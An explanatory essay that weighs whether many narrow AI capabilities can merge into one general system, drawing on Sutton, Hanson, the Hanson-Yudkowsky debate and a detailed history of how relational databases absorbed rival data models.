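# Can many narrow AI capabilities merge into one general system?

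## The argument for consolidation and the argument against it

Artificial intelligence (AI) developed as a set of separate fields. Speech recognition, computer vision, machine translation and game playing each had their own techniques and measures of success, and a program from one field was usually useless in another. Many of those fields now use the same kind of neural network, and companies sell single products that translate a contract, write software and play chess. Consolidation means replacing several separate methods or systems with one that does the work of all of them. Some researchers expect it to lead to general intelligence, meaning competence across many tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. Others expect it to lead to a very large collection of skills that only looks general.

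A product that translates, writes code and plays chess may have one ability or three, though the user sees a single chat window either way. One trained network may do all three jobs, or a language model may pass the chess position to a separate chess program and relay the move. Even a single network might contain three unrelated routines stored in one file.

A capability is something a system can do to a measurable standard, such as playing chess at a given rating. A method is a procedure for building systems, such as a learning algorithm, and developers can use one method to build many separate systems. A neural network's architecture is its layout before training, and its weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Two teams can take the same architecture and learning algorithm, train one copy on X-ray images and the other on chess games, and end up with systems that share no capability.

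Mahmood (2016), in *Some General Aspects of Intelligence*, similarly distinguished the generality of the mechanism behind intelligence, by which he meant something like a learning algorithm, from the generality of the skills that result. He wrote that organisms with different bodies and goals need different minds, but that one algorithm could shape all those minds. A field could therefore achieve the first kind of generality without the second, by using one algorithm to build many narrow products.

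### What two capabilities can share

| What they share | What this means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The user reaches both capabilities through one product | Using the product |
| Method | Developers built both with the same procedure, perhaps as separate systems | Comparing how the developers built them |
| Weights | One trained network has both capabilities | Running both tasks on that network, with no outside program |
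| Internal mechanism | The same computation inside the network does the work in both tasks | Training on one task improves the other; disabling one part of the network harms both |

This fourfold division is a working tool for judging the cases that follow, and it does not come from the works discussed below. It is useful because people who say that AI is merging often mean different rows of the table. From here on, a "bundle" is a set of separate capabilities behind one interface, whatever they share underneath.

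Sharing on one row does not guarantee sharing on the next, and evidence for the last row is the hardest to get. The usual sign is transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another. Transfer can also be negative, where training on the second task makes performance on the first worse. Negative transfer shows that two tasks compete for the same weights, but they may still have no useful computation in common. Similarly, if damage to one part of a network harms both translation and chess, that part may only read the input.

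### Four steps from separate problems to apparent generality

The argument for consolidation runs like this:

1. Problems that people treated as separate turn out to have common structure.
2. A method that exploits this structure keeps improving as its users give it more data and computing power.
3. At some point it outperforms the specialised methods, and practitioners abandon them.
4. The result covers so many tasks that it looks general.

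Databases test the third step outside AI, since one way of representing records replaced several others. The merging of speech, vision and language research, which the researcher Andrej Karpathy described in a 2021 thread, tests the first three steps together. Games test the second step, and they also show that systems can share a learning method without sharing weights, because one method can produce a different network for every game. Contests between specialised systems and general models in mathematics, finance and science show how far the third step has gone. The fourth step depends on how developers assemble large models from specialists, and on what the capabilities of a merged model have in common.

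A reader can accept the first three steps and still reject any conclusion about general intelligence, because those steps concern what works and what people use. A system "looks general" if it covers enough tasks, and a large enough bundle of narrow capabilities would do that.

### Sutton's case for general methods

The best-known defence of the second and third steps is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computing power have been the most effective by a large margin.

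His explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially but looks roughly constant over a typical research project. Within that period, the obvious way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge of the subject. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge complicates the system in ways that make it harder to scale up. Researchers who have spent years on one approach are also reluctant to leave it.

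Sutton gave four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess complained that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns to estimate how good a position is by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech statistically and needed much more computation. The statistical systems won, and deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, simple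 solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern networks build in little more than convolution, which applies one small filter across the whole image, and they perform much better.

These cases support the second row of the table. Search and learning recur across fields, and Sutton thinks both can scale without limit. But in each case, methods that relied on computation beat methods that relied on human expertise within a single field. The chess machine could not play Go, and the essay's argument does not require the speech and vision systems to merge. Sutton chose prominent examples that fit the pattern and did not count cases in which a scaled-up general method lost, so the essay does not show how often such methods win.

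The winning programs also relied on more human expertise than Sutton's essay suggests. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Loukides and Lorica describe Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, as holding a lot of specialised chess strategy and an encyclopedic stock of openings. They say that hand-crafted knowledge also found its way into the code of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Sutton's lesson still holds as an account of the trend, since later systems contain less built-in expertise, but it needs qualifying as a description of the champions themselves.

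The essay closes with a second, less-quoted lesson. Sutton wrote that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. Instead, they should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

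That sentence is hard to reconcile with large language models, which learn from a huge amount of human writing. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* presents the essay as support for larger models trained on more data. Sutton seems to be less enthusiastic. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists a podcast episode with him whose title has him calling such models "a dead end". Someone can believe in general methods and still doubt that large language models, the most successful one today, are general enough.

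### A general system made of several techniques

Loukides and Lorica thought that humans probably use many techniques to learn, and that a general AI would do the same. It would match patterns as AlphaGo did, apply rules as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson did, and search exhaustively as Deep Blue did.

Pattern matching and search are what Sutton calls learning and search, and AlphaGo already combined them. The remaining disagreement with him is over rules, meaning knowledge that people write into the system by hand.

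Loukides and Lorica's second claim, which matters more for the question of bundles, is that a collection of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general one, because general intelligence depends on how abilities are integrated and not on how many there are. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise obstacles, reason about traffic law, plan a route and remember where it is. Its makers could add a bot that talks about the destination, another that recommends restaurants and a third that plays chess with the passenger, but by this argument the additions would not give the car general intelligence.

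Integration is a reasonable thing to ask for, but the essay does not say how to measure it. The car is also a difficult example for their argument. Its recognition, reasoning and planning already work together continuously in real time, yet they say it is nowhere near general. Nobody expects it to lay out a garden, for example. So integration is not enough without breadth. In the table's terms, they are rejecting a system that shares only an interface. The natural test of what they want is transfer from one area to another, which they regarded as very difficult when they wrote. They also observed that AlphaGo's software could not master chess but that the same general approach probably could, which is the difference between sharing a system and sharing a method.

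### Hanson's toolkit view

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier worked in AI for many years, starts his argument from tools in general. He states it most fully in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop.

Hanson pointed to what people learn in school or on the job, and to what gives one company or nation an advantage over another. In both cases, he said, most of the value lies in specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones. The sizes of these tools follow a power law, with a few large ones and many small ones. If each innovation improves some tool by some percentage, then most innovations are small too, and even a big improvement to a big tool makes up a modest share of total progress. Hanson has applied the same reasoning to the market for AI services.

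He saw no reason to make an exception for intelligence. In his view, human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful but not fully general modules and use many of them for each task. Anyone who expects a few decisive discoveries has to believe that intelligence is simple underneath, which it could be if it had ten large parts but not if it had 100,000 parts.

Hanson illustrated the point with software. Most programs spend most of their time in a few lines of code. In a program of 100,000 lines, 100 might account for 90% of the running time. A brain runs in parallel, so in a brain those 100 lines would take up 90% of the volume. A scientist could therefore understand 90% of the brain as one simple structure and still understand very little of what it does. The remaining lines handle rare situations, and the animal needs those lines when such a situation arises.

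Hanson's other example was insects. When the interviewers suggested isolating some key mental tasks of bees and checking whether a computer could do them, he objected that a bee has to manage its body in a hive with predators and parasites. A machine that reproduced the bee's dance, smell and touch would be "cute, but it's not doing the bee". He made a similar complaint about people in the 1960s who reasoned that a machine able to play chess must be able to do anything.

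Hanson argued that many clever people expect intelligence to have a simple core because of academic habits. Scholars like elegant essences, and they picture intelligence as whatever John von Neumann had, which they assume was five big advantages rather than 100,000 small ones. Yet citations in mathematics, the field that most prizes such essences, follow the same distribution as citations in other fields. This is some of Hanson's firmest data, but it is indirect, because citations measure attention to papers, and he allowed that the fields might differ in some more fundamental way.

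The human species looks like a counterexample, since one kind of primate acquired an enormous range of abilities in a short time. Hanson's explanation, taken from the literature on cultural evolution, was that humans became somewhat better at watching others, at mapping what they saw onto their own bodies, at fine motor control and at making distinct sounds. Together these changes crossed a threshold, after which people could accumulate innovations across generations, though the brain's architecture stayed much the same. But if small changes in the ability to learn from others made everything from farming to mathematics possible, that ability looks rather like a general method. Hanson would answer that the power lies in what people accumulated, and that a human who grew up without it would do little better than a chimpanzee.

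Hanson and Sutton are closer here than their reputations suggest. Both think the contents of minds are endlessly complicated, but they disagree about how a machine could acquire them. Sutton trusts search and learning to collect them. Hanson thought that evolution had taken a very long time to find many of the brain's small routines, and that no easy learning algorithm would find them again.

The toolkit view also allows tasks to share tools. If many modules contribute to each task, then translation and programming should have some modules in common, so finding shared machinery inside a merged model would not refute Hanson. His view would be in doubt if a few mechanisms accounted for nearly all of the model's performance.

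### Content against architecture

Hanson had been making the case for content since 2008, when he began a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected a few deep insights to carry AI from below human level to far above it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, compared the predictions in the roughly 700 pages of that debate with what had happened.

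Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc, a project in which people enter facts about the world by hand as logical statements. Its owners say it contains about 25 million axioms. Hanson thought that serious AI projects might import this knowledge, while Yudkowsky called nearly all of it bogus. Modern systems don't need Cyc, and the review concludes that Yudkowsky was right on this point.

Hanson predicted the development of AI architecture better than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky expected the incompatible designs of 2008 to remain a barrier to sharing between AI systems. Hanson expected them to converge, because almost every technology begins in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on a few. Neural networks, and within them the transformer architecture, have very largely become the standard. Others now cite this convergence in favour of simple, general intelligence, though Hanson is the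 leading sceptic of that idea. His views are consistent because systems can share a basic design and still be complex, just as cars have similar layouts but contain thousands of parts that somebody had to get right.

Language models give some support to both sides. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should not have existed if Hanson was right, because Hanson expected developers to train separate systems for many domains, with no generalisation between them. The review found no prediction on either side clear enough to settle the matter. But it found support for Hanson's emphasis on content over architecture, because developers train such models on a significant fraction of everything humans have written, and the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits more people for data (18) than for architecture. A commenter objected, I think rightly, that Hanson had admired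 Cyc because he believed people would have to write the knowledge in by hand.

Content mattered about as much as Hanson said it would, but a single general method extracted it from text, which is closer to what Sutton would have predicted.

### The evidence Hanson asked for

Asked what would change his mind, Hanson said he wanted to see actual "lumpy" innovations, single advances that greatly improved a system's performance. As a researcher, he had noticed that papers usually included a box diagram of the system's architecture, and that good systems were good mostly because somebody had done a lot of work to make the whole thing run.

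Hanson proposed an experiment in which people build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, to measure how much each factor contributes. If a better architecture yields a 10% gain, it is worth having but hardly changes when powerful AI arrives. If it yields a gain of 10 or 100 times, one team could suddenly pull far ahead, and Hanson would have to revise his view. He said an important architectural difference between human and primate brains would also influence him.

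Anyone running this test today would have to decide what counts as architecture, since Hanson's box diagrams covered whole systems, not just network layout. The test also measures something slightly different from generality. A new architecture could improve performance a hundredfold and still produce a network full of unrelated skills. Or architecture might matter very little, and networks of every design might learn the same shared mechanisms from the same data.

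Hanson returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared, in *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023), a response to people who feared that such models might have killed everyone. A LessWrong discussion of the essay, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, reproduces several passages. In them he says the new chatbots are especially unlike the systems people fear, which would be very broadly able agents with their own plans. He grants that the rise of humans, of farming and of industry each probably came from a single underlying innovation, but counts these as the three biggest innovations in history. The passages don't mention his 2019 test or include a figure for how much the transformer contributed.

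Hanson also wrote that a system far smarter than others in most important areas would have to manage enormous problems of internal coordination. One commenter took this as a comparison with large firms and replied that the comparison fails for neural networks, because training adjusts every part of a network towards one objective, which no chief executive can do to a workforce. Training of this kind explains how the parts of a network can come to work together, but it does not establish that training on one task will improve performance on the others.

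More recent observers have found the piecemeal progress that Hanson would expect. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes improving a model's knowledge as more laborious than most people appreciate. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed to a supply chain of companies that build training environments where AI models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He noted that humans do not need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-like general intelligence is not imminent if they will not.

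The dilemma leaves out the possibility that developers pay for practice in Excel simply to have a better product this year. Still, the spending shows that at the end of 2025 they did not expect a model to become competent with office software just from training on other things. A list of the skills they bought doesn't show whether practice in Excel transfers to the browser.

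## Databases: how the relational model absorbed its rivals

Database software consolidated in this way decades before neural networks did. In the early 1970s, a company could choose between several incompatible data models, which are ways to represent records and the links between them. The relational model, which keeps everything in tables, became the standard during the 1980s. Most later rivals have ended up in small markets or have come to resemble it, and relational database vendors have copied many of the rivals' best features.

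Much of this history comes from Michael Stonebraker, a database researcher at MIT who co-wrote three of the papers discussed below. He also worked on two relational systems, INGRES and Postgres, so he has a side in most of the disputes he describes.

Suppose a shop wants to find all customers who bought a kettle and live in Boston. Before relational databases, a query like this would generally have needed a custom engineering project, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans in *Ways to think about machine learning* (2018). IBM's company history, *The relational database*, describes specialists writing entire programs to retrieve one piece of information, on mainframes that cost hundreds of dollars a minute to run.

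The shop's records are simple:

| Customer | City | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Boston | kettle, lamp |
| Ben | Boston | lamp |
| Cara | Detroit | kettle |

It also stocks a fan that nobody has bought. The answer to the question is Ada.

### The question in a tree and in a network

IBM released a database system called IMS around 1968. It arranged records in trees, in which every record below the top had exactly one parent. Someone designing a shop's database therefore had to either put customers at the top and list under each one the products that person bought, or put products at the top and list the buyers under each.

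Both trees repeat some data and have no place for other data. *What Goes Around Comes Around* (Stonebraker and Hellerstein, 2005) shows both faults with a similar example about suppliers and parts. With customers at the top, the kettle's description and price appear under both Ada and Cara, and a clerk may update one copy and miss the other. The fan has no place because nobody has bought it. With products at the top, Ada's address appears twice, and the shop cannot record a customer who has bought nothing.

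The layout also dictates the program. With products at the top, a program in DL/1, the language of IMS, looks roughly like this:

```
Get unique Product (name = kettle)
Until no-more {
    Get next within parent (city = Boston)
}
```

The program finds the kettle, then goes through the buyers beneath it and picks out those in Boston. If the designers had put customers at the top, this program would not work, and the programmer would have to write another that visits each Boston customer and looks underneath for a kettle. Even within one layout, several routes may lead to the answer, and the programmer has to judge which is fastest. The program must also keep track of its current record and that record's parent, and handle the case where an update deletes the parent. Stonebraker and Hellerstein cite a report by the computer scientist Jim Gray that IMS users needed an average of 17 test runs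 for each DL/1 statement.

A committee called CODASYL published a rival design from 1969 onwards. Its databases were networks, so a record could have several parents. The shop now keeps Ada once and the kettle once. Each sale gets a purchase record of its own, with a link to the customer and a link to the product. The fan is just a product with no purchases. The program becomes:

```
Find Product (name = kettle)
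Until no-more {
    Find next Purchase in Sales_of_product
    Find owner Customer in Purchases_by_customer
    Check whether city = Boston
}
```

This removed the duplication but made the programmer's work harder. A CODASYL programmer had to keep track of the last record visited overall, of each type and in each kind of link. Charles Bachman, the design's leading advocate, described this as navigating in hyperspace, and Stonebraker and Hellerstein suggest that it called for a wall map with coloured pins. Links could join only two types of record, so a marriage between a bride and a groom before a minister took three links. The kettle program would also stop working if somebody changed the key used to store products.

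### Why tables made unplanned questions cheap

E. F. Codd, a mathematician at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, later told one of the two historians that he began his work because IMS programmers were spending a great deal of time repairing programs after somebody changed the database. He wanted data independence, which means that programs keep working when the organisation of the data changes. Stonebraker and Hellerstein distinguish physical independence, which protects programs from changes in storage and tuning, from logical independence, which protects them from changes in the records themselves, such as a new record type that a regulation requires. They consider both important because database applications often stay in use for 25 years or more.

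Codd (1970), in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, identified three ways programs of the time depended on how data was stored. They might rely on the order of the records, on the existence of a particular index, or on a particular path through the data. He demonstrated the last with five possible tree structures for records about parts and projects. A program written for one tree that did not check which tree was in use would fail on at least three of the other four.

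Codd's alternative was the mathematical relation. Given sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, a relation is a set of n-tuples, each taking its first element from S₁, its second from S₂ and so on. One can picture it as a table in which no two rows are the same and the order of the rows means nothing. The shop needs three such tables:

- Customer (cust_no, name, city)
- Product (prod_no, name, price)
- Purchase (cust_no, prod_no, date)

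In SQL, the query language that became standard, the question reads:

```
SELECT DISTINCT C.cust_no, C.name
FROM   Customer C, Purchase S, Product P
WHERE  C.cust_no = S.cust_no
  AND  S.prod_no = P.prod_no
  AND  P.name = 'kettle'
  AND  C.city = 'Boston'
```

The user names the columns they want, the tables that hold them and the conditions the rows must meet, but doesn't specify a starting point or a sequence of steps.

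Underneath are a few operations on relations that Codd defined. The most important is the join, which combines two relations that have a column in common. To keep the notation short, take one relation LivesIn(city, customer) and another Bought(customer, product). Their natural join is

LivesIn ∗ Bought = {(city, customer, product) : LivesIn(city, customer) and Bought(customer, product)}

For the shop, this gives four rows: (Boston, Ada, kettle), (Boston, Ada, lamp), (Boston, Ben, lamp) and (Detroit, Cara, kettle). Restriction keeps only the rows that match given values, here Boston and kettle. Projection then drops the columns that weren't requested, which leaves Ada.

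The same tables will also show which products sell in Boston, or which cities the kettle's buyers live in, so nobody has to predict which questions the shop's staff will ask. Codd called this symmetric exploitation, meaning that a user can treat any combination of columns as known and the rest as unknown. To offer the same freedom through fixed paths, a designer would have to name and maintain n factorial paths for a relation with n columns, which is 6 for three columns and 24 for four.

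Such questions now took little human labour to answer, though not necessarily little computing time. Codd did not expect every question to run equally fast, and he described translating requests into efficient operations as a challenging design problem. A part of the database called the query optimiser does this work, picking the route to the data that an IMS programmer used to pick by hand. Stonebraker and Pavlo (2024), in *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around*, concede that the first optimisers were slow and ineffective. They consider the optimiser the hardest part of a database to build, even after 50 years of improvement.

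### How the contest ended

Codd's paper set off an argument that lasted for much of the 1970s. Bachman's side said that COBOL programmers would never understand the new languages and that nobody could make the relational model run efficiently. Two prototypes, IBM's System R and Stonebraker's INGRES, showed that it could run efficiently enough, and relational researchers replaced Codd's difficult notation with languages that were easier to use. CODASYL's supporters tidied up their own design in response, and the argument then died down without a winner.

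Stonebraker and Hellerstein attribute the outcome mostly to events in the market. The makers of the main CODASYL products could not move them to the VAX, a new and very popular minicomputer, because they had written them in the low-level language of IBM's mainframes. Relational vendors had the VAX market to themselves and used the time to make their products faster. On mainframes, where companies did their serious data processing, relational systems hardly existed until 1984, when IBM announced that it would sell one, DB2, for its high-end operating system. IBM continued to sell IMS as well, but customers could see that DB2 was newer and easier to use. SQL became the standard language at the same time, and its competitors lost out, including QUEL, the language of INGRES, though Stonebraker and Hellerstein describe these competitors as possibly better.

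The two historians concluded that "the elephants of the marketplace" usually settle technical debates, often for reasons that have little to do with technology. Stonebraker and Pavlo similarly complain that Oracle in the 1980s, MySQL in the 2000s and MongoDB in the 2010s succeeded through strong marketing while better products were available. They say early sales gave the companies time to fix their engineering.

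Technical merit mattered more to the 1984 decision than that conclusion suggests. IBM first tried to put a relational layer on top of IMS, in a project code-named Eagle, so that old and new programs could run on the same data. The project failed because IMS had acquired a complicated scheme for attaching one tree to another, and IBM could not make SQL work on top of it. The weakness of trees that Codd had pointed out in 1970 therefore helped force the decision. But IBM's size probably explains why the rivalry ended so abruptly, and why it ended with SQL in particular.

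For the argument about AI, this means practitioners can abandon specialised methods partly because a dominant seller backs a general one. The change can also take a long time. Many IMS databases still run today because moving them is expensive and risky, although no start-up would build anything new on IMS.

### The challengers, from objects to vectors

Object-oriented databases arrived in the mid-1980s. A programmer working in C++ might represent Ada as an object that contains a list of her purchases. To save that object in a relational database, the programmer had to convert it into rows, and then convert the rows back to use it again. The new databases stored C++ objects on disk without this conversion. Their vendors aimed at engineering design, where one person opens a large drawing and works on it for hours, and that market never grew very large. The products were incompatible with one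 another and had weak query facilities, so a programmer with the kettle question would again have had to navigate from record to record.

Relational vendors answered with "object-relational" systems, but these borrowed less from object databases than the name implies. The idea behind Postgres, the main research prototype, came from the difficulty of searching maps. A standard database index sorts values along one dimension, so it is poor at finding everything inside a rectangle. Postgres let users add new data types, such as a geographic point, and the operators and indexes to search them. It also had object-oriented features such as inheritance. A later benchmark indicated that the user-defined types and functions provided most of the gain, and that ordinary tables could imitate the object features fairly easily.

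XML, a format for documents with nested and labelled fields, came next. Its schema language allowed trees as in IMS and links as in CODASYL, along with features that database researchers had always considered too complex to attempt. Stonebraker and Hellerstein predicted in 2005 that specialized XML databases would remain a niche and that the large vendors would translate a subset of XML's query language into SQL. Informix had already implemented one of that language's operators as a user-defined function. XML databases did remain a niche, though partly because developers moved to JSON, a simpler nested format associated with the web language JavaScript.

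Google's MapReduce, from 2003, had no data model. The programmer wrote one function to process each record and another to combine the results. For the shop, the first function might pick out kettle sales to Boston and the second might remove duplicate names, provided that each record already contained the customer's city. Yahoo developed an open-source version, Hadoop, and many companies adopted it. Stonebraker and Pavlo cite a 2009 study in which relational data warehouses outperformed Hadoop. Google replied that careful engineering would close the gap, and that its users did not have to define a structure before loading their data. But by 2014 Google had dropped MapReduce, and the market for Hadoop had collapsed. Meta had meanwhile built a SQL layer on top of Hadoop. Cloudera, a leading Hadoop vendor, built a relational database that used Hadoop's file system but not Hadoop itself. Distributed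 relational databases adopted some of MapReduce's techniques for spreading work over many machines and surviving failures.

The NoSQL movement of the 2000s was the most serious challenge. The relational databases of the time did not scale well across many machines, and dozens of new products promised to do better by giving up SQL, joins and strict transactions (groups of changes that succeed or fail together). The most popular, MongoDB, stores documents in JSON. One of the shop's documents might look like this:

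```
{ "name": "Ada", "city": "Boston",
  "orders": [ { "id": 123, "items": ["kettle", "lamp"] } ] }
```

To answer the question, a program looks through the documents of Boston customers and checks the items in their orders. This layout suits a page that shows Ada everything she has bought, but it has the same structure as the first IMS tree. If the documents also include product descriptions, the kettle's description appears in both Ada's and Cara's documents, and the fan needs a separate collection. Stonebraker and Pavlo regard document databases as essentially the same as the earlier object and XML databases.

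NoSQL and relational databases then became more alike. By the end of the 2010s almost every NoSQL system had a query language resembling SQL, and MongoDB, the last holdout, added SQL to its cloud service in 2021. At customers' request, the major NoSQL vendors also added transactions, which they had previously called unnecessary. Meanwhile, the SQL standard gained a JSON data type and operations in 2016, and new distributed SQL databases appeared, offering the scale that had made NoSQL attractive. Stonebraker and Pavlo expect the two kinds of system to become effectively identical.

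Vector databases followed the same course much faster. They store embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image. Items with similar meanings get similar lists, so the shop could look for Boston customers who bought something *like* a kettle. The database can filter by city before or after it searches for similar embeddings, and a special index lets it search without comparing the query with every stored embedding.

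After ChatGPT made language models popular in late 2022, Oracle and several other vendors added vector indexes to their databases during 2023, whereas adding JSON support had taken them several years. Stonebraker and Pavlo suggest that vector indexes may have been too attractive for any vendor to leave out, or easy to add, since most vendors used an open-source library. They consider a vector index a feature rather than the foundation for a new kind of system, and they expect specialised vector databases to become unnecessary.

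Relational vendors were still copying vector indexing in 2025. Cockroach Labs, which sells a distributed SQL database, had by its own account included vector indexing compatible with PostgreSQL, the modern form of Postgres, in its mid-year release. The specialists' one real advantage in 2024 was that their products computed embeddings automatically and connected more easily to AI tools. Whether the specialists are disappearing cannot be judged from a list of features, only from data on what customers are buying.

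### What stayed separate

Several other kinds of system have kept at least part of their territory, even where the SQL standard or the relational vendors have copied their features. The position in 2024, according to Stonebraker and Pavlo, was this:

| Kind of system | What the relational side has | What still runs separately |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays | Limited arrays in the 1999 standard, multi-dimensional ones in 2023 | Genomics, satellite images and other gridded scientific data |
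| Graphs | Queries over linked records, in the 2023 standard | Long chains of links, and analysis of whole graphs |
| Key-value stores | A two-column table can do the same job | Caches, session data and storage inside other databases |
| Text search | Search indexes in all the leading products | Dedicated engines running beside the main database |

Arrays are the clearest exception. A scientific survey may record measurements by latitude, longitude and time, but a disk stores data in one dimension, so the software needs special structures to search efficiently along all three. SQL can now describe such data, but relational databases still cannot store or analyse it efficiently. Stonebraker and Pavlo expect scientists to keep ignoring relational databases. Businesses rarely need array databases, which keeps the market small.

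Graph databases are in a weaker position. Two tables, one for the items and one for the links between them, can represent any graph. In one test, the relational database DuckDB, using the new graph syntax, outperformed a leading graph database by up to ten times. But a graph database that stores direct pointers may be better at following long chains, such as friends of friends of friends.

A key-value store is about as simple as a database can be. Given the key "Ada", it returns a block of data without interpreting it. It would be a poor choice for the kettle question, because the shop's program would have to fetch every customer and unpack each block. But some developers use these systems as the storage layer underneath a full database. Meta built one, RocksDB, to sit beneath its large collection of MySQL databases, so a user who types SQL there relies on a key-value store without seeing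 it.

### One language over several engines

Stonebraker had made what sounds like the opposite argument in 2005, when he and Çetintemel predicted in *One Size Fits All: An Idea Whose Time Has Come and Gone* that the database market would break up into independent engines.

Vendors wanted to maintain a single body of code, because each additional one costs money and confuses customers and salespeople. The authors argued that the vendors had already failed, and called the appearance of a single product a "marketing fiction". Some customers use a database to record sales as they happen and need quick updates, while others look for trends in a data warehouse, a large store of past records. These two uses need different indexes and different optimisation, so most vendors in effect sold two systems under a common parser, the component that reads the user's SQL.

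The biggest difference is how the database arranges a table on disk. A database that keeps each row together can save a new sale in one write. Keeping each column together instead lets someone adding up three years of kettle sales read only the few columns they need, which helps a great deal when a record has hundreds of fields. Over the next two decades, every vendor active in the warehouse market switched from rows to columns, and Stonebraker and Pavlo describe the results as new implementations with their own optimisers and storage formats.

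Stonebraker and Çetintemel's main experiment used streams of data. If the shop wants an alert the moment a Boston customer buys a kettle, an ordinary database stores the sale and then runs the query, while a stream-processing engine stores the query and passes each sale through it in memory. The test came from a mutual fund company that wanted to know when its market data was arriving late. It covered 4,500 securities, and an update counted as late after 5 seconds for 500 of them and after 60 seconds for the rest. On one ordinary PC, the stream engine handled 160,000 messages a second, while a popular relational database handled 900.

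Both authors worked with StreamBase, which made the winning engine, and StreamBase engineers also set up the losing one, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The paper also cites a benchmark based on highway tolls, in which conventional systems were nearly ten times slower. This suggests that the advantage is real but its size depends heavily on the task.

The 2005 and 2024 papers are compatible because they are about different layers. SQL users describe the rows they want, not how the database stores them, so a vendor can replace a row store with a column store without changing the kettle query. This data independence helped SQL spread across the industry and let engineers build very different machinery underneath. The 2005 paper also predicted that streams would need a separate language as well as a separate engine, which seems to have been too pessimistic. Its authors' own product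 extended SQL with time windows, and Flink, a later stream-processing platform, has added SQL support.

Of the four things that capabilities can share, then, databases have come to share an interface much more completely than the mechanisms behind it.

### What the history implies for AI

The argument that AI will become general in the same way has to be reconstructed, because it doesn't appear in any of these database histories. Engineers once built separate systems for trees, networks, documents and vectors, but the relational model proved flexible enough to express nearly all of them. Makers of specialised databases adopted its query language, and relational vendors copied the specialised databases' features. Neural networks now seem to offer a similarly flexible representation, so one would expect general AI systems to absorb most specialised ones, as relational databases absorbed object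 databases.

The kettle query is the best evidence for this comparison because the tables' designers did not have to foresee it. Users can freely combine a few operations to ask new questions, not just run a long list of prepared tasks, so a relational database is general within its own domain.

Codd claimed universality only for his proposed language's "descriptive ability (not its computing ability)". A user can describe and retrieve almost any subset of the shop's records, but no query will reveal whether Ada would like a toaster unless somebody has stored relevant information. Researchers have no comparably exact definition of what a general AI system would have to cover.

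Engineers and standards committees added JSON, arrays and vector indexes to relational databases one at a time. Most of what the databases took from their rivals arrived this way, unlike the generality of the original design. Support for JSON did not make text search any better, so nothing here corresponds to transfer between AI capabilities. A modern relational database is a small general core with many features attached, and most of what it absorbed from rivals is in those features. This fits Hanson's expectation that powerful systems will consist of a great many tools.

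The comparison works better as a guide to business. Vector search shows how quickly an established vendor can copy a rival's feature once its product supports extensions. A company with a popular language model could similarly add a chess program without making the model itself any better at chess.

Evans drew a different lesson from the same history. He thought machine learning would spread the way relational databases had, as a component inside many products from many companies. He described relational databases as an enabling layer that was part of almost all enterprise software by the 1990s. They gave rise to Oracle, but also to SAP and, through it, to global just-in-time supply chains, and nobody expected Oracle to take over every market as a result.

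He therefore thought it was a mistake to see machine learning as one general thing on its way to becoming HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People in the 1950s imagined humanoid robots doing the housework, but they got washing machines, which wash only clothes. He expected each use of machine learning to be similarly specialized, with its own implementation, data and route to market.

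His main reason was that "data isn't fungible". More handwriting samples improve a handwriting recogniser and more turbine data improves a system that predicts turbine failures, but neither kind of data helps the other system. He compared this with databases, where the supermarket chain Safeway gains nothing if Caterpillar, the machinery maker, buys the same software.

The database comparison gives Evans's claim little support. Caterpillar's data does not improve Safeway's database because databases do not learn from data. Neural networks do learn from data, so training one is the way to find out whether one company's data would improve another company's model. Handwriting and turbines also have unusually little in common. More closely related subjects, such as two languages or law and accounting, might give a different result. The claim described machine learning reasonably well in 2018,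 when developers typically trained a separate network for each job. It is harder to apply to a model trained on text from many fields, and evidence about transfer within such models bears directly on it.

Evans, in *AI, tools and transformation* (2026), accepts that a user can now ask one model to build a tool or simply to do the task, but he does not expect the general product to replace specialized ones. A large American company uses hundreds of pieces of software, and he sees tasks moving constantly between dedicated applications and open-ended tools such as Excel and email. A firm that hires five graduates a year can track them in a spreadsheet, while one that hires thousands buys a system for it. A small team inside the larger firm may then go back to a spreadsheet because the official system is too rigid. In his view, the chatbot becomes another open-ended tool, which takes over some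 tasks and loses others to new applications. Even when software is easier to write, it is still hard to notice which tool people need and to persuade several departments to adopt it.

This argument is about how companies organise work, and Evans does not return to whether data carries over between uses. He could be right about the companies but wrong about the data, since a firm might keep buying hundreds of separate applications even if those applications all used the same model.

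## Speech, vision and language: from separate methods to one network design

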